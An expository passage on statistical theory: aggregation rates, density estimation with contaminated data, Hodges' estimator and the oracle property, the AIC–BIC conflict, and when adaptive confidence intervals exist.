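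*Optimal exponential bounds for aggregation of density estimators* (2014) explains that no rule that must pick one model from the list, including picking the best-fitting one, can guarantee an excess over the best model smaller than about √(log M/n). Rules that may combine models can reduce the excess to the order of (log M)/n. One such rule, exponential weighting, gives each model a weight that falls exponentially with its total error on the data. The user chooses a number, the temperature, that controls how evenly the weights are spread. *Aggregation with Exponential Weights is Optimal in Expectation* (2026) shows that exponential weighting attains the best possible rate on average.

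A method that does well on average can still do badly on some samples. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) notes that exponential weighting doesn't in general achieve the faster rate with high probability, although other combination rules do. It also reports that mixing two models is enough to achieve it. A user who needs a single model she can explain to others has to accept the slower rate, and the extra error is largest when every model on the list is poor.

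### When some of the data are contaminated

So far the researcher has had one kind of ignorance at a time. Two kinds that are each manageable can be unmanageable together. Liu and Gao (2018), in *Density Estimation with Contaminated Data*, study how to estimate a probability density at one point when a fraction ε of the observations come from an unrelated distribution. The researcher can estimate the density by dividing the share of observations in a window by the window's width, h. If the contamination can have any form, the estimate has three sources of error:

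- noise, about 1/√(nh), which falls as the window widens
- contamination, up to ε/h, which also falls as the window widens
- smoothing bias, about h^β for a density with smoothness β, which rises as the window widens

The second error arises because all the bad observations might lie close to the point. With 1 per cent contamination, they could add 0.1 to the estimate if the window has width 0.1, and 1 if it has width 0.01.

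If she knows ε but not β, she can use Lepski's method and add ε/h to each window's tolerance. If she knows β but not ε, she can run the method in reverse and use the narrowest window whose estimate agrees with the estimate from every wider window to within a tolerance proportional to the wider window's smoothing bias. Liu and Gao prove that she loses only a logarithmic factor in either case.

If she knows neither, she has no reliable tolerance for either version. Suppose the data show a bump about 0.05 wide and 0.2 high at the point of interest. The bump contains 1 per cent of the observations, so it could be contamination on top of a smooth density, or a real feature of a rough density with β = 0.5 and no contamination. Both explanations fit the data equally well, but they differ by about 0.2 in the height of the density, so any method must have a risk of order 0.2², or 0.04, in at least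 one of the two regimes. An oracle that knew the data were contaminated and the density had smoothness 2 would have a risk of order 0.002. With a million observations, an oracle that knew the density was rough and the data clean would have a risk of order 0.001. Ignoring constants, every method therefore has at least 20 times the risk of one of the oracles.

The problem gets worse if the density might be rougher, because the same 1 per cent of observations can make a taller and narrower bump. With β = 0.1 the bump could be about 0.66 high. Suppose a method guaranteed a risk that depends only on the true regime, shrinking with n when the data are clean and with ε when they are contaminated. With enough clean data, its risk for the rough density would be close to zero, so it would have to treat the bump as real. It would then make an error of the bump's full height when the density is smooth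 and the bump is contamination. For a rough enough alternative, that error exceeds any fixed power of ε that could have been guaranteed. Liu and Gao conclude that no method can adapt to both unknowns, even at a slower rate than the oracle's.

The conclusion depends on allowing contamination of any form. If the contaminating density must be smooth, it can't form a narrow spike, and Lepski's method adapts to both unknowns. Its risk is of the order of the usual adaptive risk or ε², whichever is larger. With 1 per cent contamination, ε² is 0.0001.

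Even with arbitrary contamination, she can get an estimate that approaches the truth as n grows and ε shrinks. She needs only a lower limit on the density's smoothness, which she uses in the reverse version of the method. But she has no guarantee of how fast the error falls. To come close to the oracle, she must know the smoothness, know the contamination fraction, or be able to rule out spikes. *Minimaxity in Robust Nonparametric Regression* (2026), which studies curves fitted to data that an adversary has partly replaced, assumes a known upper bound on the fraction replaced.

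## Checking the claim that selecting the true model costs nothing

The last section showed that a researcher who has to find out which coefficients on a long list are real can do up to 2 log n times worse than an oracle that knows. Yet many papers prove that their selection method has the oracle property defined earlier, meaning that it finds the true zeros as the sample grows and does as well as such an oracle in large samples. *Leveraging Noisy Manual Labels as Useful Information* (2025) repeats the common view that an effective procedure should have this property. Both results are correct, because the oracle property concerns each fixed set of true coefficient values separately, while the 2 log n factor concerns the worst possible set. A simple estimator from the 1950s shows how much these two measures of performance can differ.

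### Hodges' estimator

Suppose a researcher has n readings with standard deviation 1 and wants to estimate their true mean. Joseph Hodges proposed reporting the average if it is further from zero than n^(−1/4), and zero otherwise. Wu and Zhou (2016) recount in *On Hodges' Superefficiency and Merits of Oracle Property in Model Selection* that this estimator became a standard counterexample to R. A. Fisher's conjecture that maximum-likelihood estimators, such as the average here, have the smallest possible variance in large samples.

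The standard deviation of the average is n^(−1/2), which shrinks faster than the cutoff. If the true mean is zero, the average almost always falls inside the cutoff once n is large, and the estimator makes no error. If the true mean is any other fixed number, the cutoff eventually drops well below its absolute value, and the estimator equals the average. For any fixed true mean, the estimator therefore matches an oracle that knows whether the mean is zero.

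With n = 10,000, the cutoff is 0.1 and the average has a standard deviation of 0.01. If the true mean is 0.05, the average will almost certainly fall below the cutoff, and the estimator returns zero. Its squared error is then 0.0025, about 25 times the average's expected squared error of 0.0001. With n = 1,000,000, the cutoff is 0.0316, and a true mean of half that, 0.0158, gives a squared error about 250 times the average's.

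The table shows the risk of Hodges' estimator as a multiple of the sample average's risk rather than the oracle's, because the oracle's risk is zero when the mean is zero.

| Readings | Cutoff | True mean 0 | True mean 0.05 | Worst true mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.316 | 0.02 | 0.29 | 5.6 (at 0.30) |
| 10,000 | 0.100 | about 0 | 25 | 69 (at 0.088) |
| 1,000,000 | 0.032 | about 0 | 1 | 860 (at 0.030) |

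In the columns for true means of 0 and 0.05, Hodges' estimator ends up as good as the oracle. This is pointwise convergence, which means that for each true mean there is a sample size beyond which the estimator does well, but that size can differ from one mean to the next. Uniform convergence requires a single sample size that is large enough for every true mean. The last column shows that Hodges' estimator doesn't converge uniformly, because the worst ratio grows with n.

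The cutoff, n^(−1/4), falls to the true mean when n is 1 divided by the mean's fourth power, which is 160,000 for a mean of 0.05 and 100 million for a mean of 0.01. Someone who doesn't know the mean can't tell whether her sample is large enough. The oracle property also describes only the limit, so it doesn't restrict how the estimator behaves at any sample size she will actually have. If the cutoff were 1,000 for every sample up to a billion readings and n^(−1/4) after that, the estimator would still have the oracle property.

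### Fan and Li's claim

In *Variable selection via nonconcave penalized likelihood and its oracle properties* (2001), Fan and Li concluded that regression with a suitable penalty on nonzero coefficients works as well as if the correct submodel were known. Their best-known penalty, SCAD (smoothly clipped absolute deviation), sets small estimated coefficients to zero and leaves large ones unchanged. For SCAD to have the oracle property, its cutoff, which is set by a tuning parameter, must shrink to zero but grow without limit when measured in standard errors. Hodges' cutoff meets both conditions. It is 10 standard errors at n = 10,000 and 32 at n = 1,000,000.

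Leeb and Pötscher prove that any method whose probability of correctly identifying which coefficients are zero tends to 1 as the sample grows must have the same weakness as Hodges' estimator. Its worst-case risk, multiplied by the sample size n, grows without limit. The scaled risk of ordinary least squares, which keeps every coefficient, stays roughly constant.

1. Suppose all the true coefficients are zero. By assumption, the method reports all zeros with probability tending to 1.
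2. Now move one coefficient to s standard errors from zero, where s is any fixed number. The new data overlap so much with the old that any event that becomes certain in the first case also becomes certain in the second. The method therefore still reports all zeros.
3. It is then wrong by s standard errors, so its scaled squared error is proportional to s².
4. Since s can be any number, the worst-case scaled risk eventually exceeds every bound.

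The second step is surprising, since a coefficient 5 or 10 standard errors from zero seems easy to detect. It holds because a method that almost never keeps a true zero can keep a coefficient only when the evidence for it is very strong. If the method keeps a true zero only once in a million samples, it can detect a coefficient 3 standard errors above zero at most 4 per cent of the time.

The theorem also shows that the true parameter values at which the method does badly are close to zero. They can be sparse, with one small coefficient and all the others exactly zero, so a researcher who chose the method because she expected most coefficients to be zero could easily face one of them.

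### The simulation at more than one truth

Fan and Li had supported their claim with simulations, including a regression with eight predictors and true coefficients of 3, 1.5, 0, 0, 2, 0, 0 and 0. Leeb and Pötscher repeated that simulation, then moved the five zero coefficients away from zero together, in 101 small steps. The largest value these coefficients reached was 8/√n, or about 1.03 at n = 60 and 0.26 at n = 960. They ran 500 replications at each step.

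SCAD did much better than least squares at the original coefficients, but worse for a wide range of small nonzero values. In the worst case, least squares was better by a factor that grew from about 2 at n = 60 to about 3 at n = 960. Raising the tuning parameter improved SCAD's results at the original coefficients but made its worst case worse.

Leeb and Pötscher also tried the range of tuning values that Fan and Li had used, without increasing it with n. SCAD's worst case was still about twice as bad as least squares, but it no longer deteriorated as the sample grew. With this tuning, though, Fan and Li's theorem no longer guarantees the oracle property. Leeb and Pötscher object to using the oracle property to justify a particular method, not to shrinking coefficients in general, which usually helps when there are many of them compared with the number of observations.

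Wu and Zhou add that the oracle property is too easy to obtain to be evidence of quality. They start from any reasonable estimator, set to zero every coefficient that falls below a slowly shrinking cutoff, and adjust the others to fit, and the result has the property. Replacing zero with 7 in the same procedure gives an estimator that matches an oracle told which coefficients equal 7, but nobody would take that as a reason to use it.

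### AIC and BIC

The same conflict appears in AIC and BIC, the two most widely used rules for choosing a model. BIC works like AIC, but its penalty per term is log n noise variances instead of 2. When deciding on a single coefficient, AIC keeps it if its estimate is more than √2 ≈ 1.41 standard errors from zero, and BIC raises that threshold to √(log n) standard errors once n is 8 or more.

BIC is consistent, meaning that if one of the candidate models is true, the probability of selecting the smallest true one tends to 1. AIC is not, because its chance of keeping a coefficient that is truly zero does not fall as the sample size n grows. But AIC's worst-case risk shrinks at the best possible rate, 1/n, while BIC's shrinks more slowly. The table gives the risk for a single coefficient as a multiple of the risk of always keeping it.

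| Rule | Cutoff (standard errors) | Chance of keeping a true zero | Risk if the coefficient is zero | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC, any n | 1.41 | 16% | 0.57 | 1.65 |
| BIC, n = 100 | 2.15 | 3.2% | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| BIC, n = 10,000 | 3.03 | 0.24% | 0.03 | 5.2 |
| BIC, n = 1,000,000 | 3.72 | 0.02% | 0.003 | 7.7 |

*Can the strengths of AIC and BIC be shared?* (Yang, 2005) proves that no selection rule can have both the consistency of BIC and the minimax-rate optimality of AIC. A consistent rule's chance of keeping a coefficient that is truly zero must tend to 0 as the sample grows, so its cutoff, measured in standard errors, must grow without limit. The rule then usually sets a coefficient a little below the cutoff to zero, which causes an error almost as large as the cutoff. Averaging the models with Bayesian weights doesn't remove the conflict.

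In *Understanding the Literature on Model Selection and Model Combination* (2008), Yang also gives a lower bound on the loss. If a rule keeps a coefficient that is truly zero with probability q, its worst-case risk is at least of order log(1/q)/n. When q is 1 in 10,000, no rule can detect a coefficient 3.72 standard errors above zero more than half the time. When the rule misses the coefficient and sets it to zero, the squared error is 3.72² = 13.8 times the least-squares risk, so the rule's risk is at least 6.9 times as large as that of least squares. If q is 1 in 100 million, the same calculation gives 15.7. Squaring q roughly doubles this lower bound.

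*Modifications of the BIC for order selection in finite mixture models* (2025) proves that the conflict also arises outside regression, when choosing how many groups make up a mixed population.

### Assuming that small coefficients don't occur

Casella and Consonni (2009), in *Reconciling Model Selection and Prediction*, reply that Yang's proof depends on coefficients that are extreme, even pathological. In the proof, the true coefficient shrinks as the sample grows, so that it stays at half the rule's cutoff. If it instead stayed a small fixed percentage above the cutoff, the rule would detect it with probability tending to 1. They show that a rule can be consistent and also attain the best rate when such coefficients are excluded.

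The mathematics is right, but it doesn't help much at a fixed sample size. The shrinking sequence describes, for each n, the values at which the rule does badly, and doesn't assume that a real coefficient shrinks as the researcher collects data. At n = 10,000 and noise standard deviation 1, BIC's risk for a mean is at least 1.4 times that of the plain average whenever the true mean is between about 0.012 and 0.05. A true mean of 0.03 is not pathological, and the researcher has to decide whether she can rule out such values.

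Authors who prove an oracle property usually assume there are no nonzero coefficients within a few standard errors of zero. *The Lambert Penalty* (2026) holds each nonzero coefficient fixed as the sample grows, so every one is eventually many standard errors from zero. The theorem doesn't specify how large the sample must be for this to happen.

*Demixing Sparse Signals from Nonlinear Observations using Generalized Non-convex Regularization* (2026) is more explicit, and requires every nonzero coefficient to be at least

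aλ + 3λ√s/(2α)

in size. Here λ is the penalty level, s is the number of nonzero coefficients, a is a constant of the penalty, and α measures how sharply the fit worsens as the coefficients move away from their best values. If a = 3, α = 1 and s = 25, every nonzero coefficient must be at least 10.5λ. In return, when the method also sets all the true zeros to zero, its error bound doesn't include the logarithm of the number of candidates.

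An explicit minimum size for the nonzero coefficients is better than a statement about fixed coefficients, because a reader who knows the subject can judge whether that minimum is plausible. The data can't show whether the true coefficients meet it, because a method that drops small coefficients gives the same output whether they are small or zero.

### When finding the model is the aim

Another reply is that estimation error is the wrong standard if the researcher wants to know which model is true. Someone testing whether a physical law needs an extra term may care more about whether the term belongs than about its effect on squared error. In that case, AIC's 16 per cent chance of keeping a useless term is a serious defect. *Consistency of the Bayesian Information Criterion for Model Selection* (2026), which concerns how many hidden factors explain a set of measurements, points to this difference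 in purpose. AIC is designed for good prediction, so it shouldn't be expected to recover the smallest correct model.

This reply justifies using BIC to find the true model, but not the claim that BIC also estimates as well as the oracle. Even finding the true model is guaranteed only in the limit of infinitely many readings. With 10,000 readings and a true mean of 0.02, BIC wrongly chooses a mean of zero about 85 per cent of the time.

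The true model also isn't always the best one to estimate with. Dropping a coefficient that is half a standard error from zero gives a quarter of the risk of keeping it, although the smaller model is false. In Yang's example, a researcher knows the correct formula for a distribution, but her estimate of an extreme percentile from a moderate sample may still be worse than one from a flexible method that ignores the formula.

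### Choosing between AIC and BIC from the data

Liu and Yang (2011), in *Parametric or nonparametric?*, suggest checking whether one model clearly stands out at the current sample size. In the simplest version of their parametricness index, each model's score is its sum of squared errors, plus log n times the noise variance for each term, minus n times the noise variance. The index is the lowest score among the models with one term fewer than the selected model, divided by the selected model's score.

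Suppose there are 1,000 observations with noise variance 1, and the selected model has three terms and a sum of squared errors of 1,000. Its score is 3 × 6.9 = 20.7. If dropping the least important term raises the sum of squared errors by 400, the smaller model's score is 413.8 and the index is about 20, so the selected model stands out. Suppose instead that the selected model has ten terms and a sum of squared errors of 1,030, and that dropping the least important term adds only 9. The scores are then 99.1 and 101.2, and the index of 1.02 shows that the selected model is one of several that do about equally well.

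As the sample grows, the index tends to infinity if one of the candidate models is true and to 1 in typical cases where none is. A researcher can therefore use BIC when the index is above a cutoff, such as 1.5, and AIC otherwise. Liu and Yang prove that this combined rule does as well in large samples as the best candidate in both situations.

This doesn't contradict Yang's theorem, because the guarantee again holds for each fixed truth separately. When the number of true terms grows with the sample, the guarantee also requires the smallest true coefficient to be larger than about n^(−1/4), which is Hodges' cutoff. At n = 10,000 that is 0.1, or 10 standard errors. The index is therefore more useful as a warning than as a way to avoid the loss. A value near 1 is a reason not to treat the selected model as the true one, whether or not the truth is on the researcher's list.

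### Getting close to both goals

Van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2008), in *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner*, explain BIC's slow rate by looking at predictions one observation at a time. A complex model predicts badly at first, because it has more parameters to learn, and may predict better later. Bayesian comparison, which BIC approximates, adds up the errors from the beginning, so the complex model must make up for its bad start before the method selects it.

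They illustrate this with the text of *The Picture of Dorian Gray*. One model predicts each character from the previous one, and the other uses the previous two. The simpler model predicts better for about the first 100,000 characters and gains a lead of 40,000 bits, their measure of total prediction error. The complex model then predicts better, but its total error stays higher until about character 310,000. Bayesian averaging keeps predicting like the simpler model for those 210,000 characters.

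Their solution, the switch distribution, gives prior probability to sequences that start with one model and change to another. It begins to favour the complex model soon after that model starts predicting better. They prove that model selection based on it is consistent and that its predictions attain the best rate in several problems, which they describe as resolving the conflict between AIC and BIC.

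That description depends on how they measure risk. They add up the risk over all sample sizes from 1 to n, with the truth held fixed, whereas Yang considers the risk at sample size n and lets the worst-case truth change with n. By Yang's measure, the switch distribution still can't match AIC's rate. But van der Pas and Grünwald (2014), in *Almost the Best of Three Worlds*, prove that, for choosing between two nested models of a standard kind, its rate is worse than AIC's by a factor of at most order log log n, compared with log n for BIC. For a million observations, these factors are about 2.6 and 13.8, ignoring constants.

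The Hannan–Quinn criterion, an older and simpler rule, has the same rate. For one coefficient, its cutoff is √(2c log log n) standard errors, and it is consistent if c is above 1. With a million observations and c just above 1, the cutoff is 2.3, and the worst-case risk is about 3.1 times that of always keeping the coefficient, compared with 7.7 for BIC. But the rule still keeps a true zero about 2 per cent of the time. That error rate falls so slowly with sample size that consistency is of little practical use, and the researcher still has to choose between fewer false terms and a smaller worst-case error.

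If the simpler model is a single fully specified distribution, such as a fair coin, the switch distribution also lets a researcher check the evidence after every observation and stop whenever she likes. Doing so doesn't raise the limit on her chance of wrongly rejecting that model.

### Questions to ask about an oracle property

A reader can test most claims of this kind with a few questions.

- Does the guarantee cover every truth at a stated sample size, or each fixed truth as the sample grows?
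- How large must a nonzero coefficient be for the result to hold? The reader should convert the answer into standard errors at her own sample size and ask whether smaller effects are plausible in her subject.
- Did the simulations include small nonzero coefficients, from about one standard error up to a little beyond the method's cutoff? Results only for zeros and large values leave out the region where these methods do worst.
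- How does the method's worst result compare with that of least squares on all the variables? A method can look excellent on average over favourable cases and still lose this comparison.
- Does the risk refer to the final sample size, or is it a total over all earlier ones?
- Does the user need the right list of variables, or accurate estimates? Standard errors computed as if the selected model had been known in advance require a separate justification.

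## Giving a confidence interval without knowing the regime

A researcher who reports a confidence interval has to state how large the error might be, and that often depends on the regime, which she doesn't know. An interval is honest if it contains the true value with the stated probability, say 95 per cent, in every case she considers possible. An adaptive interval is honest and, in each regime, about as short as the interval of an oracle that knows the regime. In many problems a good adaptive estimate exists but no adaptive interval does.

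### Why a short interval would work as a test

With the two instruments, an oracle that knew b = 0 would report the 0.2/0.8 weighted average ± 0.88, an interval of length 1.75. The safe reading ± 1.96 gives an interval of length 3.92. No interval that is honest for every b can be shorter than 2 at least 95 per cent of the time when b = 0. The proof has four steps.

1. Compare two truths, θ = 0 with b = 0, and θ = 2 with b = −2. The precise reading centres on 0 in both cases, so only the safe reading helps to tell them apart.
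2. Use the interval as a test that rejects θ = 2 whenever the interval leaves out 2. Since the interval is honest, this test wrongly rejects θ = 2 at most 5 per cent of the time.
3. If θ = 0 and b = 0, the interval contains 0 at least 95 per cent of the time and is shorter than 2 at least 95 per cent of the time. Both happen together at least 90 per cent of the time, and the interval then can't reach 2. The test therefore rejects θ = 2 at least 90 per cent of the time.
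4. But the best 5 per cent test based on the safe reading does so only 64 per cent of the time.

The same steps rule out any length below 2.93. A finer version of the argument adds up the chance of including each possible value of θ, and shows that an honest interval has an average length of at least 3.33 when b = 0. That is 85 per cent of the safe interval's length, so the precise instrument can shorten an honest interval by at most 15 per cent, however good it is.

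Soft thresholding avoids this problem because it only has to produce an estimate. Its risk is 0.37 when b = 0 and 1.24 when b = −2, and it doesn't have to identify which value applies. In *On Adaptive Inference and Confidence Bands*, Hoffmann and Nickl (2011) quote James Robins and Aad van der Vaart's remark that an adaptive estimator "does not reveal which model it adapts to".

### Curves of unknown smoothness

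Low proved in *On Nonparametric Confidence Intervals* (1997) that the same problem affects curves of unknown smoothness. Suppose a researcher wants an interval for the height of a probability density at one point and assumes only a bound on the density's k-th derivative. Genovese and Wasserman explain in *Adaptive Confidence Bands* that the average length of an honest interval is then at least proportional to n^(−k/(2k+1)) for every density in the class whose height at that point isn't close to zero, including very smooth ones. She can achieve this rate with an interval whose length she fixes before seeing the data, using the data only to centre it.

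With a million observations and k = 1, the length is of order 0.01. If the density also has a bounded second derivative, an oracle that knew this could use an interval of order 0.004. The error of an adaptive estimate is larger than the oracle's by only a logarithmic factor here, but the interval is longer than the oracle's by a power of n.

Cai and Low (2004), in *An adaptation theory for nonparametric confidence intervals*, worked out how long an adaptive interval must be in general. Their argument compares a truth from the easy regime with a second truth that the researcher also allows for, chosen so that the best 5 per cent test rejects the second only half the time when the first is true. When the first truth holds, an honest interval contains its answer at least 95 per cent of the time and leaves out the second truth's answer at most 50 per cent of the time. The interval therefore contains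 both answers at least 45 per cent of the time, so its average length is at least 0.45 times the distance between them. The largest such distance gives the strongest bound.

Cai and Low also construct intervals that come within a constant factor of this bound. For nested regimes and 95 per cent coverage, the factor in their theorem is about 42, so the result is much more informative about rates than about the interval a user would get.

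An honest interval can even be longer than the oracle's in every regime. Suppose a curve is smooth on one side of the point and rough on the other, but the researcher doesn't know which side is which. The height changes at most in proportion to the distance on the smooth side, and to the square root of the distance on the rough side. An oracle averages readings from the smooth side only, and with a million readings its interval is of order 0.01. The researcher's is of order 0.03 whichever side is smooth. Estimation errors grow in the same way, as they did with two instruments when she didn't know which one was unbiased.

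### Data with an unknown share of contamination

The gap between estimates and intervals is much larger when some data are contaminated. In *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*, Luo and Gao (2024) study n readings, of which a share ε come from an arbitrary distribution and the rest from a normal distribution with unknown centre θ and standard deviation 1. The median has an error of order 1/√n + ε, the best possible order, and calculating it doesn't require ε. A researcher who knows ε can build an interval around the median whose length is of the same order.

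If she knows only that ε is at most 5 per cent, the best possible length is of order

1/√(log n) + 1/√(log(1/ε)).

With clean data, the second term disappears but the first remains. For n = 10,000, the interval's length is of order 0.01 if the analyst knows the data are clean and 0.33 if she doesn't. Halving the 0.33 would take 10¹⁶ readings.

The interval has to be long because contamination can hide a shift in the centre. Suppose she has a million clean readings centred on 0. Readings centred on 0.01 with 5 per cent contamination could look the same. Contamination can add readings but can't remove any, so it can hide the shift only at values where 95 per cent of the normal curve centred on 0.01 fits under the full curve centred on 0. This holds for values up to about 5.1, and a million readings usually include none beyond that. She can't rule out −0.01 either, so an honest interval must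 contain both 0.01 and −0.01 about 90 per cent of the time. Its length is then at least 0.02, five times the length of the usual interval for clean data. More readings reach further into the tail, but only very slowly, which explains the logarithm.

The result therefore depends on the shape of the tails. Suppose the clean readings follow a Laplace distribution with scale 1. If its density curve is shifted by 0.05 and scaled to 95 per cent of its height, it lies under the original curve everywhere. Even an unlimited supply of clean readings can't rule out a centre of 0.05 or −0.05, so an honest interval never gets much shorter than 0.1. If she knew ε, the length of the shortest possible interval would be of the same order as for normal readings.

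Luo and Gao's interval uses the fact that contamination can move a low or high quantile far in only one direction. Extra low readings can pull a low quantile far down, but contamination can't push it up much, because at least 95 per cent of the genuine low readings remain. A low quantile therefore gives a safe lower limit for θ, and a high quantile gives a safe upper limit. For 95 per cent coverage, she calculates the interval as follows.

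1. Choose a number t, at least 1.6. With 10,000 readings, the largest value allowed is 2.21.
2. Find the share of a normal distribution that lies more than t standard deviations below its centre, and double it. For t = 2.21 this gives 2.7 per cent.
3. Find the reading that has this share of the data below it. Add t and subtract 2/t to get a lower limit.
4. Do the same from the top of the data, with the signs reversed, to get an upper limit.
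5. Repeat for every allowed t, and keep the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit.

All the limits hold at once with 95 per cent probability, so the analyst doesn't need to know which t is best. The extreme quantiles give the tightest limits when the data are clean, but they give useless limits when the data contain many outliers, and the less extreme quantiles then determine the interval's length.

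The length of this interval is the best possible only up to a constant factor, and a cruder interval is shorter in practice. With 10,000 clean readings, Luo and Gao's formula gives about ± 0.62. But 5 per cent contamination can move the median by at most 0.066, so the median ± 0.09 is also honest at this sample size. The quantile interval is shorter only with more than 10¹⁷⁰ readings. Still, by the lower bound, no method could shorten the interval for a million clean readings from ± 0.07 to the usual ± 0.002.

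### Assumptions that allow shorter intervals

Low's paper also showed that adaptive intervals can do better when the researcher knows something about a curve's shape. Suppose she knows that it never falls. Then, apart from noise, the average of the readings to the left of a point can't exceed the curve's height at that point, and the average to the right can't fall below it. Each window on the left gives a lower limit, each window on the right gives an upper limit, and she keeps the tightest of each.

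An analyst has 10,000 evenly spaced readings of a curve, with noise standard deviation 1. If she uses 13 window widths on each side of a point, each limit needs a margin of 2.89 standard deviations of the window's average for the interval to have 95 per cent coverage. In the middle of a flat curve, the interval is then about ± 0.04. If the curve rises steadily by 1 over the whole range, it is about ± 0.14. The coverage holds in both cases without her knowing how steep the curve is.

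*Adaptive confidence intervals for regression functions under shape constraints* (2013) uses a demanding standard. It compares an interval's average length at each curve with a lower limit for any honest interval at that same curve, and this limit varies greatly between curves. *Doubly robust pointwise confidence intervals for a monotonic continuous treatment effect curve* (Doss, 2025) applies the idea to medical and social data, where a larger dose of a treatment may help or do nothing but is unlikely to do harm. The intervals can be shortest when the curve is flat, meaning that the treatment has no effect, which is one of the most important cases.

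She can also exclude the curves that cause the trouble, the rough ones so close to a smooth curve that the data can't tell them apart. For bands meant to contain a whole density, Hoffmann and Nickl prove that an honest adaptive band exists if and only if the researcher excludes the rough curves within a certain distance of the smooth class. That distance is of order ((log n)/n)^(r/(2r+1)), where r is the smoothness of the rough class. For r = 1 and n = 10,000 it is about 0.1, ignoring constants.

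Self-similar curves, which are about as rough at fine scales as at the coarser scales visible in the data, satisfy a similar but stricter condition. Hoffmann and Nickl argue that the excluded curves are exceptional, because natural ways of drawing a rough curve at random almost never produce one. But we can't tell from the data whether the true curve is one of them. Their band also requires a known bound on how rough the curve can be within its class, and without that bound some extra width is unavoidable.

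Another approach is to weaken the coverage guarantee. Hoffmann and Nickl describe a band, which they call "dishonest", that adapts without excluding any curve. For each fixed curve its coverage eventually reaches 95 per cent, but the sample size needed depends on the curve, as it did for Hodges' estimator. Genovese and Wasserman instead guarantee coverage of either the true curve or a simpler version that keeps its main features. Their method tests a series of increasingly complex models and builds the band around the simplest one that passes. The band's width is within a factor of 2 of the smallest possible under this weaker guarantee. Such a band is reliable for the broad shape of the curve, but it may miss a narrow spike.

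A researcher who doesn't know the bias of a restricted estimate can state a bound on it. Armstrong and colleagues calculate how wide an interval around the adaptive estimate must be for any given bound. The table shows the results for the newspaper estimates, with interval lengths in standard errors of the safe estimate.

| Interval | Half-length | Lowest coverage at any bias | Highest coverage |
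|---|---|---|---|
| Around the safe estimate | 1.96 | 95% | 95% |
| Test, then choose | varies | 67% | 95% |
| Soft thresholding, bias assumed zero | 1.62 | 87% | 95% |
| Soft thresholding, bias at most one standard deviation of the gap | 1.77 | 90% | 97% |
| Soft thresholding, same length as the safe interval | 1.96 | 93% | 98% |
| Soft thresholding, almost any bias | 2.11 | 95% | 99% |

If she is sure that the regression's bias is no more than about 0.1 percentage points, she can report 0.36 ± 0.25 instead of 0.43 ± 0.27. To allow for almost any bias, she needs a longer interval around the adaptive estimate than around the safe one. *Minimax and Adaptive Inference in Nonparametric Function Estimation* (2012) describes a similar result for curves, where centring an interval on the best adaptive estimate generally makes it longer than necessary. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that some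 researchers may still prefer a shorter interval around an adaptive estimate, with coverage that varies between, say, 90 and 97 per cent, to a longer one around the safe estimate that always has 95 per cent coverage. The test's interval does much worse than any of these, because it can miss the truth a third of the time.

### More limited kinds of contamination

A confidence interval can sometimes have the same order of length as an oracle's even when the level of contamination is unknown. Xie, Gao and Lafferty (2025), in *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination*, study regression in which an unknown share ε of the noise terms can take any value. Their interval for a coefficient has length of order 1/(√n(1 − ε)), the best possible order even when ε is known.

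It works because the contamination is independent of the explanatory variable x. With a single x that is symmetric around zero, the method has three steps.

1. For each candidate value β of the coefficient, calculate the errors it implies, βx − y.
2. Squash each error with the function tanh, which keeps it between −1 and 1, multiply it by x, and add up the results.
3. Keep every β for which this sum is no more than 2.88 times the square root of the sum of the squared x values, in either direction.

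At the true β, the errors are noise unrelated to x, so the terms of the sum cancel on average whatever the contamination looks like. Because tanh bounds each error, the sum's random variation has a limit that doesn't depend on ε. Contamination only makes the sum change less as β moves away from the truth, which lengthens the interval. If x has variance 1, the interval for 10,000 clean observations is about ± 0.05, compared with ± 0.02 for least squares. If half the noise terms are huge outliers, it is about ± 0.1.

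In the earlier problem, contamination could look like a shift in θ, but here it can look like a change in β only if it depends on x. The result fails if x is contaminated, and it requires many more observations than the square of the number of coefficients. The guarantee on the interval's length holds with high probability but not on average, because there is a tiny chance that every noise term is an outlier, and the interval could then be enormous.

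In an intermediate case, something goes wrong before the measurement, but the instrument works properly. For example, a sample of cells may include some of the wrong type, though the laboratory measures each cell with the same normal error. *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model* (Wang, Chai and Gao, 2026) shows that if the size of the measurement error is known but the share of wrong cells isn't, the best interval length for clean data is of order n^(−1/4), which is 0.1 for n = 10,000.

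Suppose the readings centre on 0 with variance 1. They might all come from the right cells, with θ = 0, or θ might be 0.1 and 40 per cent of the cells might be of another type that centres on −0.15. The average reading is 0 in both cases, but the variance is 1.015 in the second. With 10,000 readings, the standard error of the variance is 0.014, so the researcher can't reliably tell the two cases apart. If she doesn't know the variance of the measurement error, a slightly larger variance is no evidence of a second cell type, and no honest interval can be shorter than order n^(−1/8), or about 0.3 here. Wang and colleagues also prove that no interval can both be honest under arbitrary contamination and match the best length for this milder kind, so she has to decide beforehand which kind to allow.

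Missing readings cause a similar difficulty, because high values might be more likely to go missing than low ones. Ma, Verchand and colleagues (2026) study normal readings with a known standard deviation in *Adaptive confidence intervals with missing data*. If a fixed share is missing at random and the researcher knows this, the width of her interval is of order 1/√n. If she can't rule out a link between the values and which ones are missing, the width is of order 1/√(log n), even when no link exists. If there is a link, an oracle that knows its possible strength does no better than 1/√(log n), so not knowing doesn't change the order of her interval's width. If no readings are missing, she can see that, and the width is again of order 1/√n.

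The table compares the orders, without constants, for 10,000 readings when nothing is wrong. For missing data, "nothing is wrong" means a fixed share is missing at random.

| What she can't rule out | Oracle's order | Best order without the oracle's knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Contaminated noise in a regression | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Wrong cells, known measurement error | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Wrong cells, unknown measurement error | 0.01 | at least 0.32 |
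| Values linked to missingness | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Any contamination, normal readings | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Any contamination, Laplace readings | 0.01 | doesn't shrink with n |

### Looking at any time and at any quantity

An interval may also need to be longer because the researcher decides what to report only after seeing the data. Suppose she tracks M quantities for up to T days, and each gives one reading per day with noise standard deviation 1. If she chooses one quantity and one day t in advance, the average of that quantity's first t readings ± 1.96/√t is a valid 95 per cent interval. If she can instead stop on any day and report whichever quantity looks most striking, her intervals must hold for every quantity on every day at once.

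Shihab and Habib prove that the squared half-length must then grow by a factor of order log M + log log T. Under their comparison contract, this extra length does not count as a cost of adaptation.

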